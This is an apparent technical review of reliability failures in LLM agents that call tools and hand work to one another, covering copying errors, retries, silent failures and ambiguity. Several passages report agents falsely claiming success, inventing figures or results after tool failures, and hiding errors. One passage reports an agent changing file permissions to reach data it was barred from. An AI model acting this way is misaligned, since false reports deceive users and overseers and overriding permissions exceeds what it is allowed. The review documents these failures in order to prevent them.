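| Model | All tasks | Exact values (of 15 runs) | Timing (of 12 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 13 | 6 |
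| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0 | 4 |

The most common failure among mid-performing models was a wrong value. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was using something after it had expired. In one example, an agent receives three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If it uses the shortest-lived link first, its downloads start at 0, 8 and 16 seconds, all in time. If it leaves that link until last, it starts that download six seconds after the link expires. On a separate task that limited the rate of requests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every run because they kept retrying, while Claude Opus 4.6 waited and passed all three runs.

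The overall score is a poor measure of copying alone. Wang and colleagues count a missing field or a premature retry as an integrity failure, and one of the five exact-value tasks also requires the agent to verify a signature. Some tasks need long coordination between services, and Claude Opus 4.6 never passed several of these. Copying failed most clearly on a task that requires the agent to recall an 8,192-byte web address from earlier in the conversation, where every model scored zero.

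In the Qwen 3.5 family, the score jumped from zero at 4 billion parameters to 56.6% at 9 billion, then rose more slowly to 70.7% for the largest model. The jump mostly reflects whether the model kept trying, because the 4-billion model stopped after one or two failed attempts, before the server had tested any value. The Ministral models improved gradually, from 6.1% at 3 billion parameters to 28.3% at 14 billion.

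The GPT results are more worrying for anyone who runs an interface. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a base model and differ only in later training, but the score fell from 70.7% to 48.5% and then rose to 74.7%. On the two tasks with the longest single values, a web address and a token, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 passed all six runs and GPT-5.1 passed none. A firm that upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have broken a working connection without changing its own code. Wang and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made exact copying less reliable. This is plausible, but they had no access to OpenAI's training.

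Telling GPT-5.1 what had gone wrong helped little when Wang and colleagues had it retry 42 of its failed runs. It passed six with no hint, eight when told the type of failure, and five when told the wrong type. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Copying in newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the leaders in that table. The *ContractBench* entry in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, explains how to run the benchmark on other models but lists no scores. The nearest evidence comes from plain copying tests, where models did better than the zeros on the 8,192-byte address might suggest. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but when copying long runs of one letter they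 often stopped too early or too late.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a task closer to interface work. They asked models to turn a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 instrument readings into a Python list. The readings came from simulated oscillations, so similar stretches kept recurring. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the inputs and did worse on longer ones.

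There are two ways to copy a string. One is to track position, fetching the 40th character when writing the 40th. The other is to look at the last few characters written, find the same characters in the source, and write whatever follows them. The second method works well on a random token, in which any short sequence is likely to occur only once. In a repetitive string it finds many matches and can continue from the wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained small models to copy and found that they used a mixture of both methods. They also proved that two layers of a standard model are enough to copy by position, so the failure seems to come from what models learn in training rather than from a basic limit.

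Guo and colleagues built a small model that keeps track of its position in a string. It records the distance from the start as four remainders, after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Together, the remainders uniquely identify every distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. After training on strings of up to 2,000 characters, the model copied nearly perfectly up to about 5,005 characters, but beyond that its accuracy fell sharply on most kinds of string. Using this method would require changing how models are built, so it doesn't help a firm that rents a model. Login tokens and signatures are easy to copy because they are mostly random. An ID padded with a few zeros is probably short enough to be safe too. Long, regular data such as meter readings is riskier.

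Small models are far less reliable even with random text. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters synthetic login keys to copy, and they got between 42.8% and 67.2% exactly right. In one key, a model changed a single capital P to a lowercase one. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the correct next token, by subtracting the score of its strongest rival:

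Δ = *z*(source token) − max *z*(any other token)

Δ was large for most correctly copied tokens, and errors clustered where it was close to zero. The paper's method finds where the text written so far occurs in the source, proposes the text that follows it there, and adds a small learned correction to Δ before accepting each token. The share of exact copies rose from 51.9% to 70.3% on average across keys, code, scientific articles and contracts, and from 54.5% to 88.4% for keys alone. The method needs access to the model's internal scores, so a customer of a hosted model can't add it.

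### Changes made by other software

Even when a model copies a value exactly, the value may change before it arrives. Wang and colleagues note that a tool may cut off long inputs, a library may rewrite "%2F" as "/", and other software may reorder the parameters of a signed address. ContractBench deliberately reproduces such changes, so a failed run doesn't by itself show that the model miscopied the value.

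*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) traced 47,828 commands that coding agents had run in 261 sessions of real work on Windows, checking what each program on the way to execution received. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Most of these changes merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of such cases the wrong command ran without any error. On Linux, Claude Code changed none. Ten of the 22 MCP servers tested also changed a value, including one that turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash and reported success.

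Failures caused by the surrounding software are often blamed on the model. In one test, 13 models had to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only one of 39 runs, and in 19 the agent wrongly reported success. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge the causes of 102 failures from the real sessions, and it attributed 97 to the agent's model. The reference labels, based mainly on human review, attributed 56 to the surrounding software. A team that trusted the judge might pay for a better model without fixing the fault.

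Conventional clients can run into these faults too, but they send text in a few known formats, so a programmer can find the problem once and fix it. Yang and colleagues deliver the command in a form that the faulty step doesn't interpret, such as a file, and refuse any command that can't be delivered intact. This recovered 79.2% of the changed-command failures in their benchmark.

### Giving the model a reference

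A more general remedy is to withhold the value from the model. When a tool returns a signed address, ordinary code stores it and shows the model a short name, such as "@HANDLE:url_1" in Wang and colleagues' example. The model writes that name in its next tool call, and the code replaces it with the stored address before sending the request. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) calls this pass-by-reference, as opposed to pass-by-copy. Unlike a copy, which grows with the data, a reference is only a few digits long even for a large object.

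*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes a version that works with existing tools, including those on MCP servers. A wrapper around each tool looks up any references in the input, runs the unmodified tool, and stores the output if it is large. *CaveAgent* (2026) and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) keep whole objects in a running program, and the model writes code that refers to them by name.

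References restore byte-for-byte copying up to the point where the code sends the request, because the model never rewrites the value. But the model can still pick the wrong reference. If it writes "url_2" instead of "url_1", the code will send the wrong address, so names should be hard to confuse. References also don't stop links from expiring, but the code that holds a link can record its lifetime and renew it in time. MCP's basket IDs give less protection, since the model still has to copy the ID.

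There is little evidence of how large the benefit is. Wang and colleagues recommend references but didn't test them. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared ordinary tool calls with having the model write code that calls the tools and can pass results between them in variables. On a benchmark of office tasks, writing code saved about 97,600 uncached input tokens per task, with similar or slightly better quality. Agents that had only a command line did better still. These results cover token use and overall success, but not how often values were corrupted. Tzanis and Klontzas come closer to measuring that, since their model chose among stored values and invented none, though it sometimes chose the wrong one.

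A reference doesn't help when the model has to work on the content, for example to shorten a delivery note or find an order ID in a customer's email. Another company's agent also can't use a reference if it can't reach the same store. In that case, the sender's code has to put the real value back into the message. A typed field is preferable to prose, which the next model would have to copy again, because facts can become distorted over several handoffs.

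When the model must write an identifier itself, ordinary code can check that the same string appears in the email or in an earlier tool result. This check would reject SO-48218 if the customer had mentioned only SO-48213. If the email mentioned both orders, either ID would pass.

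## Error signalling: how a system learns that an exchange has failed

A miscopied order ID does little harm if the warehouse rejects it and the order system learns of the rejection. Conventional programs pass on such errors almost automatically, so it is easy to overlook that the order system needs to be told. When a language model is part of the exchange, the error message can fail to arrive, or arrive and have no effect.

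### How formal interfaces report failure

Web APIs report the outcome of a request in a three-digit status code, separate from the content of the reply. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. The body of the reply can add a declared error such as OUT_OF_STOCK. Inside a program, a function that can't finish throws an exception with a named type, and the normal sequence of steps stops until other code catches it. If no code does, the program usually crashes, but it never runs the lines that would have followed, such as one confirming a shipment.

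When a client gets no reply, it relies on a timeout, a limit such as 30 seconds after which it stops waiting and treats the call as failed.

What the caller should do next depends on the kind of error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds, shown here with examples from the warehouse:

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 503: service overloaded | Send the same request again |
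| Fixable | 400: quantity must be a whole number | Correct the request, then send it |
| Unrecoverable | 403: no permission to order | Stop and tell someone |
| Ambiguous | 404: no such item | Depends on why the item is missing |

A conventional client follows a fixed rule for each error code. After a 503 it might retry after one second, then two, then four, and then give up. After a 403 it never retries. A language model instead generates its next action from the error message. Woo and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on transient errors, and five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

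### Retries and duplicate orders

Suppose the order system sends the warehouse a request to ship 12 bottles and the call times out. The request may have been lost, it may still be in a queue, or the warehouse may have shipped the bottles and its confirmation was lost. The order system can't distinguish these cases. If it sends the request again, the customer may get 24 bottles, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none.

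Retrying a request is safe if it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's quantity to 12 is idempotent, but adding 12 to it isn't. For requests that aren't idempotent, engineers use an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to every attempt at the same operation. The warehouse records the keys it has acted on. If a key arrives again, the warehouse returns the original result without repeating the operation.

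This can break down when a model writes the retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the request itself:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

Making a key by hashing the request and the time period works if ordinary code stores the request and resends it unchanged. But a model may write "blue bottles, needed by 3 April" in the notes field the first time and "12 blue ones for 3 April" the second time. The hash then changes, and the warehouse treats the retry as a new order. A retry that falls in the next time period also gets a new key. It is safer for ordinary code to create one key per order and reuse it for retries. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the details of the charge have changed, so a reworded retry causes an error instead of a second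 charge.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

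Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as it would if the request had never arrived. An agent that would eventually resend a lost request must therefore also resend a delayed one, if the delay is long enough. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few APIs document one.

Idempotency keys let an agent retry safely without knowing whether its first attempt succeeded. When every service accepted them, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. When ordinary code attached the keys instead, 99% of runs carried out every action exactly once.

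### Four forms of silent failure

A silent failure is an exchange that goes wrong while every component reports success, such as a duplicate shipment that the agent reports as a success. Silent failures take several forms, some of which can occur without a model.

A service may return a plausible value in place of an error. Suppose the order system requests the number of blue bottles in stock but misspells the name of the colour filter. The warehouse system ignores the filter, counts every bottle and returns 340 with status 200. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one fault of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs, and one count that was 691 times too large.

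*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none. Writing the size range as "51-200" instead of the required "51,200" returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size limit. Every call returned status 200, the code for success. A programmer would probably discover these rules once, while writing the client, but a model chooses its words again for each request.

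Much silent failure comes from leaving rules out of the schema. Li and colleagues sent malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. Where the schema contained the rule, all 111 requests produced an explicit error, partly because a gateway validated every request. Where the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Twelve models then used such services for ordinary tasks. They noticed 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases they told the user that no matches existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Adding the permitted terms to the schema cut the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

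An agent can also fail silently by reporting success for an action that never happened, such as telling the order system that twelve bottles have left the warehouse when it never called ship_goods. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Most ended well. Among those that failed, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but in only 3% of telecom cases, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result. Asking another model to judge the conversations worked poorly because the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of completion, so checking the warehouse's own shipping records is a much better test.

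A model can also turn an error into reassuring prose. For example, a warehouse system returns OUT_OF_STOCK, and the model reports that "the order is being processed". The next program then receives a sentence instead of an error code it could act on. The effect is much the same when the model leaves the problem out of its report.

Finally, a model may adapt to a change in the interface without reporting it. Suppose the warehouse replaces its "quantity" field, which counted bottles, with "cases". A conventional client fails on its next order, and a programmer has to look into it. A model placing an order for twelve bottles may read the new description, write 12 in the new field and order twelve cases. If it correctly writes 1 instead, the customer gets the right order, but the firm still doesn't know that its documentation and its other clients are out of date. A model may also weaken its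 request to fit the options available, which Li and colleagues call a semantic downgrade. If the warehouse stopped accepting "each" as a unit, the model might order a case without reporting that the customer had asked for single bottles.

### What agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced single faults into multi-step tasks and recorded whether agents treated the result as a problem. The six models, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of wrong values that looked normal. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where the call had worked. An instruction to check each result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

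Incomplete data is especially dangerous. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases and caused a tool to fail in each. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the right answer was $48,750, because it had received only half the rows and added them up correctly. The results across 2,100 runs varied greatly with the fault:

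| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest report or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine fault types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Agents rarely solved a task after a permission error, but they usually admitted when they failed. With incomplete or malformed data, they mostly accepted what they got and never repeated the call. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, gave false answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27.2% of runs with incomplete data.

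The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But the reasoning models in Kraishan's test noticed faults less often than ordinary models from the same families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Both results may be right, because the first test counted false answers and the second recorded whether the agent treated a result as a problem. Choosing a reasoning model isn't a dependable way to catch bad data.

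A language model is less likely to hide a failed tool call when the failure is clearly marked. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and made every tool call return something unusable. When the reply had the status "error", the model never invented a value or a false excuse under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, it did so in 45.3% of cases. Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Ordinary code can read that line, so it restores a formal signal to a prose reply. Every call in the test failed, though, so the figures don't show how often the model would mark a good result as failed.

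Newer models are still vulnerable when nothing marks the failure. Dip and colleagues asked three GPT-5.6 models to count catalogue records through an API with faulty filters. They gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs, and the worst was GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing in a single reply showed the fault, but extra requests could reveal it. For any correct stock system,

blue bottles + bottles that are not blue = all bottles

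If the warehouse ignores the colour filter, all three requests return 340, so the two filtered counts add up to 680 instead of matching the total of 340. Ordinary code can run this test without having the correct counts. The test misses faults that keep the sum correct, and it must account for records that have no colour.

### MCP's error flag

MCP marks a failed tool call with an isError flag, which goes first to the client, the software that runs the model. Woo and colleagues note that the client should pass the flag on to the model. The model may then retry the call, change its arguments, try another tool or tell the user. It may also carry on as if the call had succeeded, because the flag doesn't control what the model writes next.

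The flag also doesn't distinguish an overloaded service from a denied permission. Woo and colleagues built software that infers the type of error from its wording and adds a sentence of guidance, for example that repeating the call should work. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for those of 32 to 70 billion. But it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the errors and couldn't classify most of the others. Software given the exact type of each fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points. If tools reported errors using a short list of standard types, the type wouldn't have to be inferred.

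The position of an error message in the conversation can change how a language model responds to it, whereas a conventional client would not behave differently because an error code had moved a few lines down. In one setup, the software removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in the user's earlier message. In all 60 trials, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix, despite an instruction to stop. When the same kind of note came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 trials.

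In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. Without added guidance, Qwen3-32B reported the problem in three of six runs and wrote a file of made-up results in the other three. With guidance, the two models tested reported it in all 12 runs. Woo and colleagues warn against advising a retry when repeating the action could do harm, as with a payment, unless the service can recognize duplicates.

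A warning may also need to show the agent what it can do next. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached warnings to suspicious tool results. The warnings helped only when they listed other tools the agent could use.

None of this helps if the server doesn't set the flag. A warehouse server might catch a database error and return an empty list with isError set to false, and the model would then proceed as if there were no blue bottles. Correcting that one line of server code is probably easier than training every model to treat empty lists as possible errors.

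### Recovering from errors that stop ordinary code

Models can also work around some errors that would stop a conventional client. If the warehouse renames a field and rejects the old name, a conventional client fails on every order until someone changes its code. Kraishan's agents noticed a renamed field in 91.2% of cases. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with the renamed field matched a fault-free run 59.2% of the time, so the renaming had little measurable effect on the outcome, though the agents needed an average of 1.85 extra steps. A tool that had disappeared was harder to work around, and the match rate fell to 39.9%.

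Kaynar and colleagues designed each task with a second route to the answer. When a file or record was missing, agents still found the right answer 58.6% of the time. In a separate test, letting agents change the permissions on a file they couldn't read raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions is impressive if someone had set them by mistake, but it is a security breach if they were there to keep the agent out.

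The comparison is a little unfair to conventional code, which handles temporary faults well with a retry rule. Models have the advantage with errors that the programmer didn't anticipate. For a small firm with no programmer on call, an agent that keeps orders moving after a field is renamed may well be worth the risk of an occasional mistake. The order system should still log every rejected request, including those that the model corrected on the next attempt. Otherwise the firm may not learn that the field has changed until the model gets it wrong.

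### Failing at once or giving a best-effort answer

Many programmers prefer a system to stop as soon as something is wrong, because the error is then close to its cause and hasn't affected anything else. Others want a system to keep working as well as it can. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) take the second view in *SAGAI-MID*, writing that in production "a failed transformation is worse than a best-effort one". Their software uses language models to convert messages between systems as they run. If a converted message fails validation and a vote among several model outputs doesn't fix it, the software falls back on a last tier of fixed rules, which matches similar field names, converts known units and always returns something.

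This is reasonable for a weather reading that people look at on a screen. Suppose the last tier copies 18.5 °C into a Fahrenheit field. The app shows 18.5 °F, which is well below freezing, on a June afternoon in Amsterdam. Users can see the mistake, the humidity and wind speed are still useful, and another reading will arrive soon. If the same reading controls the heating in a greenhouse, the heaters come on in summer, and receiving no reading would have been better.

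Suppose the message is a payment. The invoice system records €120 as 12,000 cents, and the bank's format has an "amount" field in euros. Larsen and Moghaddam list unit conversions for temperature, speed and length, but not money. The field names match and the number is valid, so the rules could pass 12,000 through unchanged, and the supplier would receive €12,000. If the conversion had failed, somebody would have had to enter the payment by hand.

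A simple comparison shows when best effort makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the best-effort output is right, *H* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *D* the cost of failing and waiting for a correction. Best effort is cheaper on average if

(1 − *p*) × *H* < *D*, or *p* > 1 − *D*/*H*

For the weather app, *H* and *D* are both tiny and about equal, so almost any accuracy is enough. If a delayed payment costs €20 and a wrong one costs €2,000 to fix, best effort has to be right more than 99% of the time. The best version of SAGAI-MID converted 90% of its test messages correctly. None of the ten test scenarios was a payment, and the last tier receives only messages that the earlier steps couldn't handle. The premise therefore does not hold for payments.

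Dip and colleagues compared the two policies directly. One version of their software withheld any count that failed a consistency check, and another tried to repair it by counting in a different way. They ran both on 216 tasks with faults they had not designed the software for:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the count unchecked | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Repair a failed count | 79 | 102 | 35 |
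| Withhold a failed count | 41 | 53 | 122 |

Withholding cut the wrong answers by more than half but also lost half of the correct ones. It is probably worthwhile for an automatic purchase, especially since 49 of the wrong answers from the repair method were labelled as verified, but it may not be for a rough stock figure on a website.

Returning a suspect value with a warning works for a conventional program with a rule for warnings, but it is less reliable when the receiver is a model. In the main test by Dip and colleagues, seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulty runs with no protection and in 70.1% with a warning. Telling the models that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%, though one model was still wrong 59% of the time. When the software withheld the value, the rate was 1.7%. If a payment depends on the number, ordinary code should keep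 a suspect value from reaching the model.

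## Ambiguity: how unclear messages spread along a chain of agents

Ordinary code can withhold a stock count that fails a consistency check, but it can do much less when two programs interpret the same message differently, because both interpretations are sensible and no check fails. A formal interface mostly prevents such mismatches by defining each field in advance. Agents that hand over work in natural language have to interpret each message, and the next agent builds on the previous agent's interpretation.

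### Ambiguity, missing information and plain error

A message is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. It is missing information if no reading supplies something the receiver needs. A plain error is a clear statement that is wrong. "Please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4" is ambiguous about the date and is missing the order ID. If the customer wanted two dozen and typed "a dozen" by mistake, the message also contains a plain error, which no reader could detect from the text alone.

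These problems need different remedies. Context or a question can settle an ambiguity, but missing information has to come from somebody who has it. Finding a plain error requires comparing the message with another source, such as the customer's usual order.

Suppose the firm sells blue bottles and blue jars, and ships both singly or in cases. "The blue ones" could then mean bottles or jars, "a dozen" could mean twelve single items or twelve cases, and "3/4" also has two readings. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible orders, all valid under the warehouse's schema. A model that reads each phrase correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole order right only 73% of the time (0.9³).

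Context often reduces the number of possible orders. If the email arrives on 20 March, a deadline of 4 March makes no sense, so four orders remain. If this customer has only ever bought bottles, two remain. Some ambiguities are harmless. If the warehouse ships everything the next day, it doesn't matter which date the customer meant.

Errors begin when the sender and receiver interpret a message differently. Suppose the order system's model interprets a customer's request as twelve single bottles by 3 April and writes "A dozen blue bottles by 3/4, please" to the warehouse's model. The warehouse's model interprets this as twelve cases by 4 March and replies "Confirmed, a dozen blue bottles by 3/4". The reply repeats the ambiguous wording, so it doesn't reveal the difference. A reply that restated the order as "12 cases of BLU-0417 by 4 March 2027" would have revealed it.

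Two models can also agree on a wrong reading. If a customer writes "3/4" to mean 3 April, and each model independently reads it that way 80% of the time and as 4 March otherwise, the two agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). That includes the 4% of cases in which both choose 4 March.

### How mistakes add up over several handoffs

Mistakes at handoffs accumulate in the same way as copying errors. If a message goes wrong at each handoff with probability *p*, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere in a chain of *n* handoffs is

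1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each handoff independently has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% over ten handoffs and 64% over fifty. A failure rate that looks tolerable in a test of one handoff can therefore be far too high for a long chain.

The formula assumes that handoffs fail independently and that no later agent repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that each handoff has a probability *r* of correcting a message that has already gone wrong. The share of wrong messages after *n* handoffs is then

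*p* / (*p* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *r*)ⁿ]

With *p* at 2% and *r* at 10%, about 12% of messages are wrong after ten handoffs, and the share never rises above 17%, however long the chain becomes. Without repair, the share would approach 100%.

Errors are not independent when agents share the same misreadings. If all ten agents run the same model, and 2% of orders contain a phrase that this model always misreads, every handoff fails on those orders. Only 2% of orders go wrong, rather than the 18% expected if errors were independent, but the failures are harder to find because all the agents interpret the phrase the same way.

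Ambiguity also behaves differently from random noise. Once the first agent has turned "3/4" into "2027-03-04", the date is no longer ambiguous to later agents, but nothing shows that it was a guess. If the guess was wrong, later agents receive an ordinary error in a valid format. Most experiments on chains of agents begin at this point, with a definite wrong value, and track what happens to it.

### Wrong figures in a chain of four agents

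For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent sees only the previous agent's text.

In one experiment using 140 questions about real filings, 346 wrong figures were inserted into the researcher agent's output. Dollar amounts and other large numbers were changed by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold became $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst agent computed an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributed the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer praised the reasoning as sound.

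Singh and Pawar then tried two ways of finding the wrong figures after each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source, and ordinary code compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparing numbers | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
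| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst calculated new figures from the raw ones. A checker has to redo the calculation to find the error in "an 8.3% increase". A wrong figure can also drop out of the text as it passes along the chain, so some of the fall may not reflect missed errors.

In a second test, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and varied where the checks took place. The checks were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values. After each handoff, the code marked wrong figures and passed a correction to the next agent.

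| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with none of them | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all. This goes too far, because the end check could detect a wrong figure but nothing could correct it afterwards, so the share of wrong figures that survived was bound to be close to the share with no checks. A fairer comparison would have sent the faulty report back for revision. The results for the separate checks are better evidence for checking early. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the wrong figures, the next caught 51.7%, and the last caught only 10.7%.

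These results also show that assuming the checks are independent can be misleading. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) and predict that 10.6% of wrong figures should survive. But the three checks together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped. The later checks mostly caught figures that the first had already caught, and added only 1.5 percentage points. Only 16.2% survived, because some of the figures that escaped the checks later disappeared without being corrected.

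The lower quality score came mostly from gaps. In 87 of 266 cases, the check removed a wrong figure but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one. The score measured only whether a report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well. The checks were very accurate and rejected a correct figure only once.

The experiment is useful but indirect evidence about an order system, because it measured inserted numerical errors rather than ambiguity. The code could compare those errors with reference values, but no reference value shows whether "a dozen" meant bottles or cases. The agents were also older models, GPT-4o-mini in the first test and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second, and all of them wrote free text. A typed field holding the original cost figure might have kept that figure easy to check at every stage, but Singh and Pawar didn't test this.

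### Chains in which later agents correct mistakes

Errors don't always grow as they pass along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into individual claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that were more poorly supported. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

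One study tracked claims as they passed from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected 35.2% of the claims and made 19.4% less wrong, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. The agents also deleted 11.4% of the claims and introduced errors into another 3.8% that had been true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, slightly below the 0.792 of a single agent. A model can lower its share of unsupported claims by saying less, but this is harmful if it deletes needed information, such as a delivery date.

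Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. Each model's average matches the average for its position, which means that in the main test GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest score of the three, always went third. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. So later agents did correct some of the ambiguity, but less than the main result suggests.

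Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, while Singh and Pawar gave each agent only the text just before it. The studies also covered different topics. A later agent may well be able to fill in how photosynthesis works from general knowledge, but not what Boeing spent in a particular year. An order is like the Boeing figure, because general knowledge doesn't reveal what this customer wants. The easiest precaution is therefore to send the customer's email along with the record, so that every agent can refer to the original words.

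### Vague wording and lost caveats

To study ambiguity itself, an experiment has to change how clearly a message is worded and keep everything else the same. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, come close to this. They gave an agent a handoff with a sensitive fact, such as someone's medical appointment, and a warning about sharing it. The agent then had to write something for an audience that shouldn't see the fact. Only the warning changed. The table shows how many of 48 outputs contained the sensitive fact or a listed equivalent:

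| Warning in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the improvement came between the second and third rows. "Please consider not disclosing" is still polite and tentative, but it names the action to avoid, whereas "use discretion" leaves the reader to work out what to be discreet about. In a warehouse, "confirm the date before shipping" would probably achieve much more than "handle the date carefully". The test covers vague wording rather than wording with two definite readings, and it uses only 12 invented scenarios, each with four different tasks.

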